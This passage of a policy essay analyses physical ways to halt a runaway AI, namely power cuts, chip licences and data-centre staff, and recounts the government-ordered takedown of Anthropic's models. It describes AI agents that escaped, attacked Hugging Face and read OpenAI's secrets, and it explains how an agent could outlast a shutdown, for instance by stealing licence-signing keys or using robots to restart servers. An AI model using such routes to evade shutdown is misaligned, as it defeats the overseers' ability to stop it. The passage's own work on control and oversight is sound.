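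The trigger in every case is a shortage of electricity. In the 36 years before the law passed, ERCOT ordered firm load shed only four times, in 1989, 2006, 2011 and 2021. An AI emergency is very unlikely to coincide with such an event, and ERCOT cannot declare a shortage because an agent has escaped. But the switches will work the same way whatever the reason for using them, so Texas could add AI emergencies to the law as a second trigger without rebuilding the equipment.

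The industry would resist. While the bill was before the legislature, Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, whose members include Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google, warned that even a "momentary interruption" could have serious consequences for customers such as governments, police, hospitals and banks, The Spokesman-Review reported. This objection is weak when power is cut during a shortage, because data centres have batteries and generators to cover interruptions. It is much stronger against a shutdown meant to stop an AI, which would have to disable the backup power too.

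### From order to dark servers

Suppose officials know which building an agent is in and ask a court to order the building's electricity cut. Assume the judge grants the order after 24 hours, the utility takes another hour to disconnect the site, and the backup generators have enough diesel for 48 hours at full load. Courts and utilities could be faster or slower, but the table shows where most of the delay comes from.

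| Hours after the request | Site with diesel backup | Site with its own gas turbines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Running on grid power | Running on gas, with the grid in reserve |
| 24 | The judge grants the order | The judge grants the order |
| 25 | Grid power stops; batteries carry the servers until the generators start | Grid power stops; the turbines keep running |
| 73 | The diesel runs out and the servers go dark, within minutes | Still running |
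| Later | Dark, unless a tanker has arrived | Running until someone stops the turbines or their gas supply |

The diesel site takes about three days to shut down, two of them on backup power. July's agents spent only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Even if the judge granted the order immediately and the utility cut the power within a minute, the servers could still run for 48 hours. If the operator stopped other work and reduced the load to a quarter, the same diesel might last about a week.

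At the site with turbines, the order would achieve nothing by itself. Officials would also have to order the gas supplier to stop deliveries, and the site might then switch to stored diesel. If nobody had told officials about the turbines, they might not discover the problem until hour 25.

The authorities could also order the data centre's operator to keep its generators off. The servers would then lose power at about hour 25, when the batteries ran out. But an operator willing to obey that order could instead turn off the agent's machines and leave everyone else's running. Cutting grid power is most useful when the operator refuses to cooperate, which is also when the generators are most likely to start. The authorities would then have to send people to the site to stop the generators.

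### What a power cut would still add

Cutting the electricity is still worth keeping as a way to stop AI. The largest deployments need substations, transmission lines and cooling on a scale that is difficult to hide. Loudoun County's main cluster of data centres can draw more than 4,200 MW, and nobody could move that capacity to another state in a week. Building a new substation takes far longer than copying a file of weights.

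Electrical controls also fail for different reasons from software controls. A missing credential or a flaw in a monitoring program has no effect on a circuit breaker. Suppose a software halt fails 10% of the time and a power cut fails 50% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 5% of the time, so even an unreliable backstop halves the risk. The benefit shrinks if one cause can defeat both. The agent in the Brown scenario has broken into utilities, and many breakers take commands over a network. A hand-operated switch at the substation would make the two controls more independent.

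The grid could probably cope with the sudden loss of demand. When data centres drawing about 3,800 MW disconnected without warning in July, PJM brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limit in about nine minutes. A planned disconnection of a single site would normally be much smaller. A sudden return of demand can also disturb the network, but operators can reconnect a large site gradually once the emergency is over.

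Before a power cut could be used, lawmakers would have to decide who can order it and on what evidence. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds that even who should decide remains unclear, as do what a kill switch would shut off and when its use would be justified. DW reports that under a proposal from US congressman Ted Lieu, the affected AI company would disable or throttle its own technical processes instead of using a physical switch. The plan therefore depends on the lower rungs of the ladder.

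The order would need to cover every source of power at once, including batteries, generators, turbines and fuel deliveries. It should go to the data centre's operator as well as the utility, with a court review soon afterwards, because a hearing beforehand could use up the time in which the cut would help. Operators could also arrange their circuits so that one tenant's machines can lose power without affecting a hospital's records in the next room. Drills would show whether that works, and how long it takes at three in the morning. (Staff may already have an emergency power-off button, but it can be far less selective.)

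Officials would also need to know in advance where the computers are and what powers them. PJM has proposed a registry of large electricity users that would record whether they brought their own supply. Texas requires large customers to disclose substantial backup generation when they apply to connect. Utilities could also ask what the computing is for. Hydro-Québec has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining, and a customer that misdescribes its use can face different connection costs.

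NERC's draft rules would register the owners and operators of computing sites that draw at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more. That should cover the biggest AI data centres. But a server with eight AI processors draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so a site could run thousands of these servers and stay below 50 megawatts. The leased machines in the Brown scenario might well be in a building that isn't on the register.

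## Does the supply of chips give anyone a way to stop a running system?

Many buildings run AI, and some are not on any register, but nearly all get their chips from a few companies. Those companies, or the governments that control their exports, could refuse to supply a dangerous developer. The developer's existing chips would keep running, because an installed chip needs electricity and cooling but nothing more from its maker.

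### From factory to data centre

Nvidia designs most of the processors sold for AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Server makers such as Super Micro then build the chips into computers for cloud firms and developers. Google and Amazon design some of their own chips, but they also depend on outside factories. Companies need a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell advanced chips to certain countries, including China.

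Any of these parties can reduce the flow of new chips, but a cut early in the chain takes longer to affect a data centre. If a server maker holds back a shipment, the buyer may notice within weeks. TSMC can keep making chips with the machines it already has, even if ASML stops selling new ones.

The largest buyers generally commit to chips several quarters ahead and receive them in batches, so an incident that lasts only days is unlikely to coincide with an order or delivery. Even if it does, a supplier that refuses to deliver only stops the buyer from adding chips.

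### How fast a fleet shrinks without deliveries

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while Meta trained a model on 16,384 Nvidia chips. Faulty chips caused 148 of them, and faults in the chips' main memory caused another 72. Those 220 faults equal 1.34% of the number of chips, or about 9% a year at that rate.

If every fault destroyed a chip and the rate stayed constant, the share of the fleet still working after t years would be e^(−0.091t). The real loss may be smaller, because some faults clear when a machine restarts. It may also be larger, because the figures cover less than two months and chips may fail faster as they age. The table therefore includes a lower and a higher rate.

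| Assumption | Working after 4.5 days | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the faults are permanent | 99.97% | 98% | 93% | 85% |
| All the faults are permanent | 99.9% | 91% | 76% | 53% |
| Chips fail for good three times as fast | 99.7% | 76% | 44% | 15% |

At the middle rate, a fleet the size of Meta's would lose about 18 chips during a 4.5-day incident. A single agent needs very few of the rest, so attrition is no threat to a small deployment. If the agent's model fits on one server with eight chips, the fleet would take 84 years to shrink to that size, although other parts would fail long before then.

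Spare parts could matter more than chips. If one dead chip disables its whole eight-chip server and nobody can repair it, then at the middle rate only 48% of the servers would still work after the first year, although 91% of the chips would. Technicians could recover most of the difference by moving good chips out of broken servers. An embargo on fans, power supplies and network equipment would make these repairs harder, but operators could take those parts from broken servers too.

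Owners normally replace chips before the chips fail, because they can earn more from limited power and floor space with faster ones. If a supply cut made replacements unavailable, owners would probably run their old chips for longer.

Cutting off the supply of chips does far more to limit growth than to stop a running system. A developer that had planned to double its fleet every year would have less than half the chips it planned a year after the last delivery, and about a fifth after two years. Barnett and colleagues accordingly treat a moratorium on chip production separately from controls on chips in use. They think a worldwide moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, because the hardware it requires may not exist yet. That argument doesn't apply to a system that is already running, since its hardware already exists.

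### Four years of export controls on China

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He also expressed "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers were not sending them (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*). If he is right, the chips are being diverted further down the supply chain, where Nvidia has even less control.

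The number of diverted chips may be large. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro in March 2026 for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a March case in which prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that would be more than 60,000 chips, nearly four times as many as Meta used for its 54 days of training.

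Some Chinese developers may be able to use American chips without smuggling them. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that they were using the chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Limits on where chips can be shipped do little if the developers they target can rent chips in other countries.

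This leakage doesn't prove that the controls failed, because Chinese companies would presumably have bought many more chips without them. A single American developer would also have fewer ways around a refusal to supply chips than a whole country's industry has. But after four years of controls, Chinese developers are still running large models. The June order against Anthropic's models was also an export control, as Perez explains, but it restricted access to the models rather than to chips.

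### Chips that stop without a licence

A renewable licence would give someone control over chips after they are sold. The think tank CNAS proposed this in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). According to Axios, a chip under this "operating license" would not run without valid authorisation.

One design puts a small security processor on the chip. It holds a public key, which can check digital signatures but cannot create them. The licensing body keeps the matching private key and uses it to sign a licence that names the chip and sets an expiry date. The security processor checks the signature and date before the chip accepts work. When the licence expires, the processor blocks or slows further computation until a new one arrives. Because an owner might tamper with the clock, the licence could instead allow a fixed amount of computation.

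An operator can defeat an ordinary remote shutdown command by disconnecting the chip from the network. But if the operator disconnected a licensed chip, its licence could not be renewed, and the chip would stop when the licence expired.

The length of the licence determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. If the licensing body decides at a random moment to stop a chip, the chip keeps running for half the licence period on average. That is 15 days for a 30-day licence, 12 hours for a one-day licence and 30 minutes for a one-hour licence.

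Short licences create a different danger, because a failure of the licensing service could stop chips unintentionally. Suppose that chips renew their licences only at expiry and that expiry times are evenly spread. An eight-hour failure, the length of Railway's outage, would stop about 1% of chips with 30-day licences but every chip with a one-hour licence. Renewing early would protect the chips, but it would also give a runaway system more time to run.

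Someone must also know of a reason to refuse a renewal. A licensing body handling millions of renewals would have to automate them, so the chips would keep running unless a person or monitor intervened. In July, the licenses for OpenAI's chips would have renewed normally throughout the 199 hours before the alert that led to the halt.

### Locks for old chips and new ones

A simple version of the lock might work on chips already in use. James Petrie argued in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) that a firmware update, which changes the chip's built-in software, could add licensing to chips with certain common security features. Nvidia's H100 appeared to have those features. But owners would have to install the update, and Petrie acknowledged that someone with physical access to the hardware might defeat it.

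*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers stronger designs, in which a separate processor monitors how the AI chip is used and enforces agreed rules, and an enclosure protects both the processor and the chip from tampering. Such a device could check more than an expiry date, but it would have to be built into new hardware.

Assessments of the technology's readiness differ. According to Axios, CNAS says that versions already exist but need hardening against sophisticated attacks. Barnett and colleagues give hardware-enabled limits on computing their lowest readiness rating, which is for technology without working prototypes. The two views are compatible if CNAS means the components, such as signature checks, and Barnett and colleagues mean a complete system that can resist a determined owner. Resisting such an owner is harder than locking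 a phone against an ordinary thief, because a state or a large company could use a laboratory to attack the chip.

Even a perfect lock on new chips would leave the old ones running. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that computing power for AI would grow tenfold in two years. At that pace, if every new chip had a lock, unlocked chips would provide only about a tenth of the total computing power after two years. But that tenth would be roughly all of today's chips, which are enough to run today's systems.

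### Who would hold the keys, and why Nvidia objects

The licensing body might be the chip maker, a government agency or an international organisation. Several bodies could also share the power to issue licences. If each renewal needed signatures from three of five bodies, any three could stop a chip by refusing to sign, and a thief would have to steal three keys to forge a licence. Requiring all five signatures would make forgery harder, but any one body could then shut down everyone's chips.

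Foreign buyers would be wary of chips that Washington could turn off, and might buy from a maker that left out the lock. Axios reports that CNAS therefore wants the countries with access to this technology to coordinate so that all cutting-edge chips include the lock. This would be hard to achieve, because a country that stayed out could sell unlocked chips to buyers who disliked the arrangement.

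Nvidia rejected the idea of built-in controls in August 2025, soon after China's internet regulator had questioned it about alleged backdoors in its chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company as saying "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia argued that a built-in control would help hackers, and cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device from the 1990s that gave officials a way to read users' communications. Researchers found security flaws in it, and the government abandoned the plan.

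Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but the security problem is real. An attacker who blocked renewals could turn off the chips behind a hospital's software, and a runaway agent that stole the signing keys could renew its own licences. The agents in July read hundreds of OpenAI's secrets, so a key on a networked computer would be an obvious target. The key would be safest on a device with no network connection, but it would be hard to use such a device to sign new licences every hour.

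A licence is also an imprecise way to stop an agent if whoever controls the licence knows only which data centre the agent is using. One chip may serve many customers, and the agent's work may move between chips from one request to the next. Like a power cut, the lock is most useful when the operator refuses to help. It could also stop chips taken to a country beyond the reach of any court order.

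### The bills before Congress

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 4 December 2026 three chip bills had the approvals they needed to be added to the annual US defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and the president had to sign it.

| Bill | Main provisions | Timing | Effect on a system already running |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, and targets Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad | At least 18 months for the sales ban | Might deprive a Chinese firm of rented chips, but leaves the chips it owns running |
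| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad | Within a year of enactment, in an August 2025 draft | Helps officials find a chip, but does not stop it |
| MATCH Act | Restricts the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment | 150 days for partner countries to align their rules | None, though it reduces future supply |

The bills look fairly likely to pass. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, gave it the same day. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but in 2025 Nvidia successfully lobbied to have an earlier chip measure removed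 from the bill.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, comes closest to requiring the infrastructure that a licence would need. If it became law in December 2026 with the one-year deadline in the August text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), its tracking requirement might not take effect until December 2027, more than two and a half years after the bill was introduced.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier text, listed on-site audits, certifications by US companies and "ping-based" checks as ways for companies to meet the requirement. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying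 the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, but put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia's conduct supports his account. Faisal reports that on 30 November the company announced that firms outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

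None of this would create a kill switch. Under wording quoted by the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, nobody may read the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group claims that the act forbids kill switches, but Nvidia could still add one voluntarily, or a later law could require one.

Tracking would still help with a halt, because officials have to find a chip before they can have it turned off. But the act covers only chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. If a runaway agent were running in a Virginia data centre on chips that had never left the country, the act would not require anyone to track them.

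## Could the staff of a data centre stop it?

People still have to keep installed chips powered, cooled and repaired. In many server rooms they can also press a button that cuts power to everything in the room, and backup generators cannot restore it. This button is the nearest thing a data centre has to a physical off switch, but it covers only one room or hall, and the people who can reach it seldom know what the machines are computing.

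### Who is on shift

Very few people run a large data centre at night. John Booth, a consultant quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels*, says three is usual, with perhaps more during the day. Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, thinks sites differ too much for any rule of thumb. The Irish Labour Court's *Recommendation No. LCR23184* involved 21 critical facility engineers, who look after power and cooling. If each works 40 hours a week, about five are on duty at any moment, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Security guards and the technicians who replace server parts would be extra.

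Some of these people may be new to the site. Junior operators have the highest turnover, according to the Uptime Institute's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025). *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 53% of data centre operators had trouble finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier.

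Equinix, which runs data centres for more than 10,000 customers, describes its staff's work as installing and maintaining hardware and managing power, cooling and security. Operators in another city can watch temperatures, restart a server, move its work elsewhere or shut down a whole row, but somebody has to be in the building to replace a failed part or reset a machine that doesn't respond to remote commands.

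### A button for one room

The emergency power off button dates back to a 1959 fire at the Pentagon, according to TechTarget's *emergency power off (EPO) button*. Somebody had stored magnetic tape too close to a lamp, and the fire did more than $6 million of damage. Fire-safety officials published their first standard for computer rooms three years later.

UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* describes a typical installation. Each exit door of the server room has a covered button, and pressing any of them cuts power to every machine and circuit in the room. Backup power makes no difference, because the button cuts the supply inside the room. Under the rules, anyone who sees a present danger or safety concern should first contact the department's staff, and should press the button only if no staff are available. The rules were presumably written for fires and electric shocks, not for software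 that is hurting people in another state.

Many sites may not have an emergency power-off button. A contributor to NANOG's *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*, a discussion among network engineers, explains that US electrical rules require the button only in computer rooms that use looser wiring methods. Since 2011 the code has also let owners move the button away from the exits or, if the local inspector agrees, leave it out, according to TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* (2010). Most large AI data centres were built after 2011.

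EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* lists several conditions that an owner must meet to leave out the emergency power-off button. They include an approved procedure for removing power, and qualified people who are always available to tell emergency crews how to disconnect the equipment. If the staff at such a site walked out, police or firefighters who came to shut down a hall might find no button and nobody who knew the procedure.

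Owners dislike the button because people press it by mistake. TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* calls accidental presses a major historical cause of outages, usually because somebody mistook the button for a door release. An accidental press was also the likely cause of the 2021 failure that stopped much of New York's subway for hours. Covers and less obvious locations reduce such mistakes but make the button harder to find in an emergency.

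The button can also fail to work when someone presses it. In an anecdote on NANOG, a safety department insisted on testing a button that nobody had tried for a couple of years. Staff shut everything down first, and when a colleague pressed the button, nothing happened because a shorted wire had blown a fuse in its circuit. Another engineer suggested wiring the circuit so that any break in it would cut the power, which is the principle behind OpenAI's Control Room.

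A working button would stop everything running in that hall within seconds, but it would also cut off every other customer there. A widely used model runs in many halls, often at several sites, so pressing it would remove only part of the model's capacity, and the rest would keep answering requests.

### If everyone walked out

If the entire staff left and nobody replaced them, the servers would keep running at first. Generators burn diesel only during tests while grid power is on, so missed fuel deliveries would not matter immediately. Failed parts would accumulate slowly. At the failure rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, the site would lose about 1.4% of its servers in the first week, assuming that every chip fault permanently disables an eight-chip server.

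Cooling could fail much faster. On 30 August 2023, lightning 18 miles from a Microsoft data centre campus in Sydney caused a dip in the power supply that disrupted 20 chillers, the machines that cool the water used to remove heat. Thirteen did not restart automatically. Three technicians went from roof to roof restarting them, but when they reached the last five, the water was too hot for those to start. Some equipment in two halls shut down automatically as temperatures rose, and staff began shutting down the rest remotely just under three hours after the dip. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* reported that Jetstar and the Bank of Queensland lost service completely.

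Microsoft first said the night team was too small and raised it from three to seven. It later explained that three was only the number of people available to reset chillers, and that they would have been enough if they had started with the most heavily loaded halls. With nobody on site, all 13 chillers would have stayed off. An AI hall might overheat sooner. Donnellan and colleagues found that racks most commonly draw 4 to 5 kilowatts, but about one operator in seven now has racks drawing more than 50, mostly because of demanding work such as AI training.

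A site without staff would therefore be vulnerable to the next power fault that somebody has to fix by hand. Northern Virginia has had disturbances like those that disconnected its data centres about once a year. An empty site that needed someone to reconnect it after one would run out of diesel. Smaller local faults, like the one in Sydney, would add to the total. The table compares one such fault a year with four.

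| Time after the walkout | Servers lost to failed parts | Chance of a fault that needs staff, at one a year | The same chance, at four a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.4% | 2% | 7% |
| 30 days | 6% | 8% | 28% |
| 90 days | 16% | 22% | 63% |
| 1 year | 52% | 63% | 98% |

These figures are rough and leave out routine cooling maintenance, such as cleaning filters and treating water, which would start to matter over weeks or months. Still, the site would probably run for weeks and possibly for months. Failing parts would cause only a slow decline, because the operator could move work off the broken servers. A halt would more likely come suddenly, when a power fault left a hall without cooling or electricity. Even if such faults happened four times a year, the chance of one during a 4.5-day incident would be about 5%.

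Automation is making sites less dependent on people. Microsoft has changed its software so that the chillers restart without help. *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (Sheera, 2026) reports that robots at Meta already move heavy racks and inspect failures, although they struggle with corners. Meta is also testing a robotic arm that would turn devices on and off, and a robot that swaps network cables, which one employee thought could do up to 80% of some colleagues' work. The company says it needs more workers, not fewer. If the arm proves reliable, a remote operator, or an AI agent with the operator's credentials, could use it to restart a server that a technician had switched off.

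### Would anyone press the button?

A technician can usually see which customer rents a rack, but not what its machines are doing. In July even OpenAI's staff did not know that their agents were attacking Hugging Face. Someone would therefore have to phone the technicians on duty and persuade them that a particular hall was dangerous. The technicians would be right to be suspicious, since a saboteur could make the same call.

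The escalator accident near Boston shows that people may not use a stop button just because it is there. Two of the riders who passed the trapped man pulled at him briefly before moving on, and someone called for help after about twenty minutes. Perez concludes that some riders were willing to intervene, but none reached for the button. They may not have noticed it, or may not have thought passengers could use it.

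In most respects the riders had the easier decision. They could see the victim, needed no permission, and would not have lost their jobs for pressing the button. A technician has none of these advantages, but has been trained on the equipment and may have practised an emergency procedure. The person who finally stopped the escalator was a transit employee. One accident is also weak evidence of how often people fail to act, and Perez cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine of ten public conflicts. The accident is better evidence that somebody should have the specific job of stopping the machine than that nobody would act.

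Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* proposes something similar, but with an independent body making the decision. The proposal is modelled on the range safety officer at a rocket launch, who decides when to destroy a failed rocket. That officer has clear criteria and is watching the rocket. A data-centre technician would need equivalent information about the AI system, which usually only the developer or deployer can provide.

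### Protection for workers who stop unsafe work

Several legal systems protect workers who act against a danger, but the protection varies in ways that matter here.

| Rule | What a worker may do | Whose safety counts |
|---|---|---|
| US workplace safety regulation, upheld by the Supreme Court in 1980 | Refuse a dangerous task | The worker's own |
| EU workplace safety directive, 1989 | Take appropriate steps if no superior can be reached | The worker's and other people's |
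| UK Employment Rights Act, 1996 | Take appropriate steps against serious and imminent danger | The worker's and other people's |
| US offshore oil and gas rule, 2013 | Stop the work, without fear of reprisal | Anyone's, as well as the environment's |

The US workplace regulation would do little to protect a technician who shut down a customer's servers to keep strangers safe. It covers workers who refuse to put themselves in danger, and a runaway agent would not make the server hall dangerous to the technician. The British wording is more likely to help. In a 1999 case about a chef who refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, an appeal tribunal held that "other persons" could include the public. But the employee must reasonably believe that the danger is serious and imminent, and the steps taken must be appropriate. An unverified phone call might not justify that belief, and cutting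 power to a whole hall might not be appropriate if it also disabled a hospital's records.

The offshore rule is the best model of the four because it covers stopping work and specifies who decides when work may resume. A version for data centres could authorise the shift leader to disconnect named racks on a verified request from the developer or a public authority, and protect the leader from dismissal even if the request proved mistaken. Whistleblower laws can protect an employee who reports a danger, but the agent keeps running while the report is reviewed.

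### Strikes and walkouts

The nearest recent case to a walkout by data-centre operators was a 24-hour strike planned in October 2024 by facility engineers at Meta's data centre in Clonee, Ireland. They objected to a new roster with more night and weekend shifts. Meta said that only a small number of workers were involved and that it had plans to keep the site running normally, according to The Irish Times' *Accusation of ‘union-busting’ denied in Meta data centre dispute* (2024). The union accused Meta of threatening to outsource the jobs, which Meta denied. The union put off the strike before it began and took the dispute to the Labour Court, according to The Irish Times' *Stoppage at Meta data centre deferred as union seeks Labour Court engagement* (2024).

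In its 2025 recommendation, the court names the employer as Runways Information Services, not Meta, but the union, the job title and the roster change all match. The employer declined to attend, and the court, ruling a year after the planned strike, made no recommendation on the shifts. Irish unions must give at least a week's notice before striking, which is longer than the agents' whole campaign against Hugging Face and gives an employer time to find replacements.

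Other workers have more experience of striking but less control over the servers. KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026) reported that thousands of California security guards walked out over pay in September 2026. Their union's members guard the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, but the models run in data centres elsewhere. Construction workers could delay a new data hall but could not stop one already in use. Their unions are also moving closer to the industry. Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) describes agreements with Meta and OpenAI, and union officers who discourage members from criticising data-centre projects in public. More than 1,200 employees called in July for a way to pace AI development, but they work for the developers, not for the companies that maintain the buildings.

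Data-centre staff sometimes organise. Workers at a lottery-technology company's data centre in Pueblo, Colorado, voted for a union, according to CODE-CWA, which campaigns to unionise technology workers. But many data-centre workers have little job security. A contractor planned to lay off 66 non-union workers at a Meta-linked site in Oregon in June 2026 (Ziegler, 2026, *Prineville data center with connection to Meta will lay off 66*). In an older dispute described by FoodBev, a union said Unilever had about 14 contract staff marched out of two data centres with a few hours' notice. If a technician threatened to switch off a customer, an employer willing to do that could remove them long before any tribunal heard the case.

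## How fast did a government get a leading model taken offline?

On 12 June 2026, the US government used phone calls and a letter to get two of Anthropic's models taken offline for every customer in the world, nine hours after demanding it. Officials feared that attackers would misuse the models. Anthropic had not lost control of either one, so this was not a runaway deployment, but it is a rare timed case of a government getting a leading developer to halt a model that the public is already using.

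Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests.

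### Nine hours on a Friday

The times below are Eastern. Most come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which drew on unnamed sources on both sides. The exact time of the letter comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic released both models |
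| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon warned officials that it had got past the safeguards |
| Friday 12 June, morning | Officials pressed Anthropic for hours to withdraw the new model, by their account |
| 1 p.m. | The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received an export-control letter |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lost access |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide |

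Stopping the model took about a day, counted from Amazon's warning because there was no confirmed harm to count from. If Amazon called at 8 p.m. on Thursday, officials took 17 hours to reach an ultimatum. The letter followed four hours and 21 minutes later, and Anthropic took about another four hours and 39 minutes to comply. If July's agents had started at the time of Amazon's call, they would have taken over several Hugging Face clusters by 9 a.m. on Friday, four hours before the ultimatum.

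Officials also already had export controls in mind when Amazon called. According to Axios' *They screwed us*, the government had threatened Anthropic with them a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic revoked the access. The government might respond more slowly to an emergency that officials had not thought about.

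### How a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could have access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. It did not instruct Anthropic to switch anything off.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), describes the tool the government used, an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately, without the public consultation a new rule would need. The department had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home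 country, so the order covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

Anthropic could not cut off only the users the order covered, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not whether a user in Ohio is a citizen, a permanent resident (whom the export rules do not count as foreign) or a visiting student. The order was already in force, so the only safe course was to cut off everyone. Lutnick intended this. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call that evening, in which Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the order meant the model couldn't stay available.

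The halt was so broad because Anthropic didn't know which of its customers were American. A developer that had checked every customer's citizenship could have obeyed the same letter and kept serving Americans. The letter would also have been poorly suited to stopping July's agents, which OpenAI was running itself, because American staff running a model on American servers are presumably not exporting it.

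Even in June, the law fit the order poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, while his order covered the whole world. Someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers but not its weights or code, and the department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department could reply that foreign developers copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, but people can also reverse-engineer ordinary compiled software, and the rules on foreigners inside the United States exempt such software.

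The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. thezvi guessed that Anthropic would probably win if a judge considered the merits, but that suing would mostly end its chance of settling.

### What each side says about the talks

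Both sides agree that the government asked for the models to be taken offline and that they were still online when the letter arrived. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and that Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials told Politico the order was a last resort after hours of talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

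People close to Anthropic say the company had told the government several times about the 9 June release and heard no objection. Anthropic says it had explicit approval. Anthropic's side also says that the 1 p.m. caller cited a national security threat without giving details, and that the company never refused to resolve the issue.

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If Anthropic offered to review the evidence while keeping the models online, it could honestly say it had not refused to deal with the problem, but officials who wanted the models taken offline first would have seen that offer as a refusal.

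The role of Amazon, Anthropic's investor and cloud provider, is less clear. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent with concerns about Fable and Mythos, but the Financial Times reported that he had raised only broader worries about frontier models. At least five other companies contacted officials before the shutdown.

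### "Fix this code"

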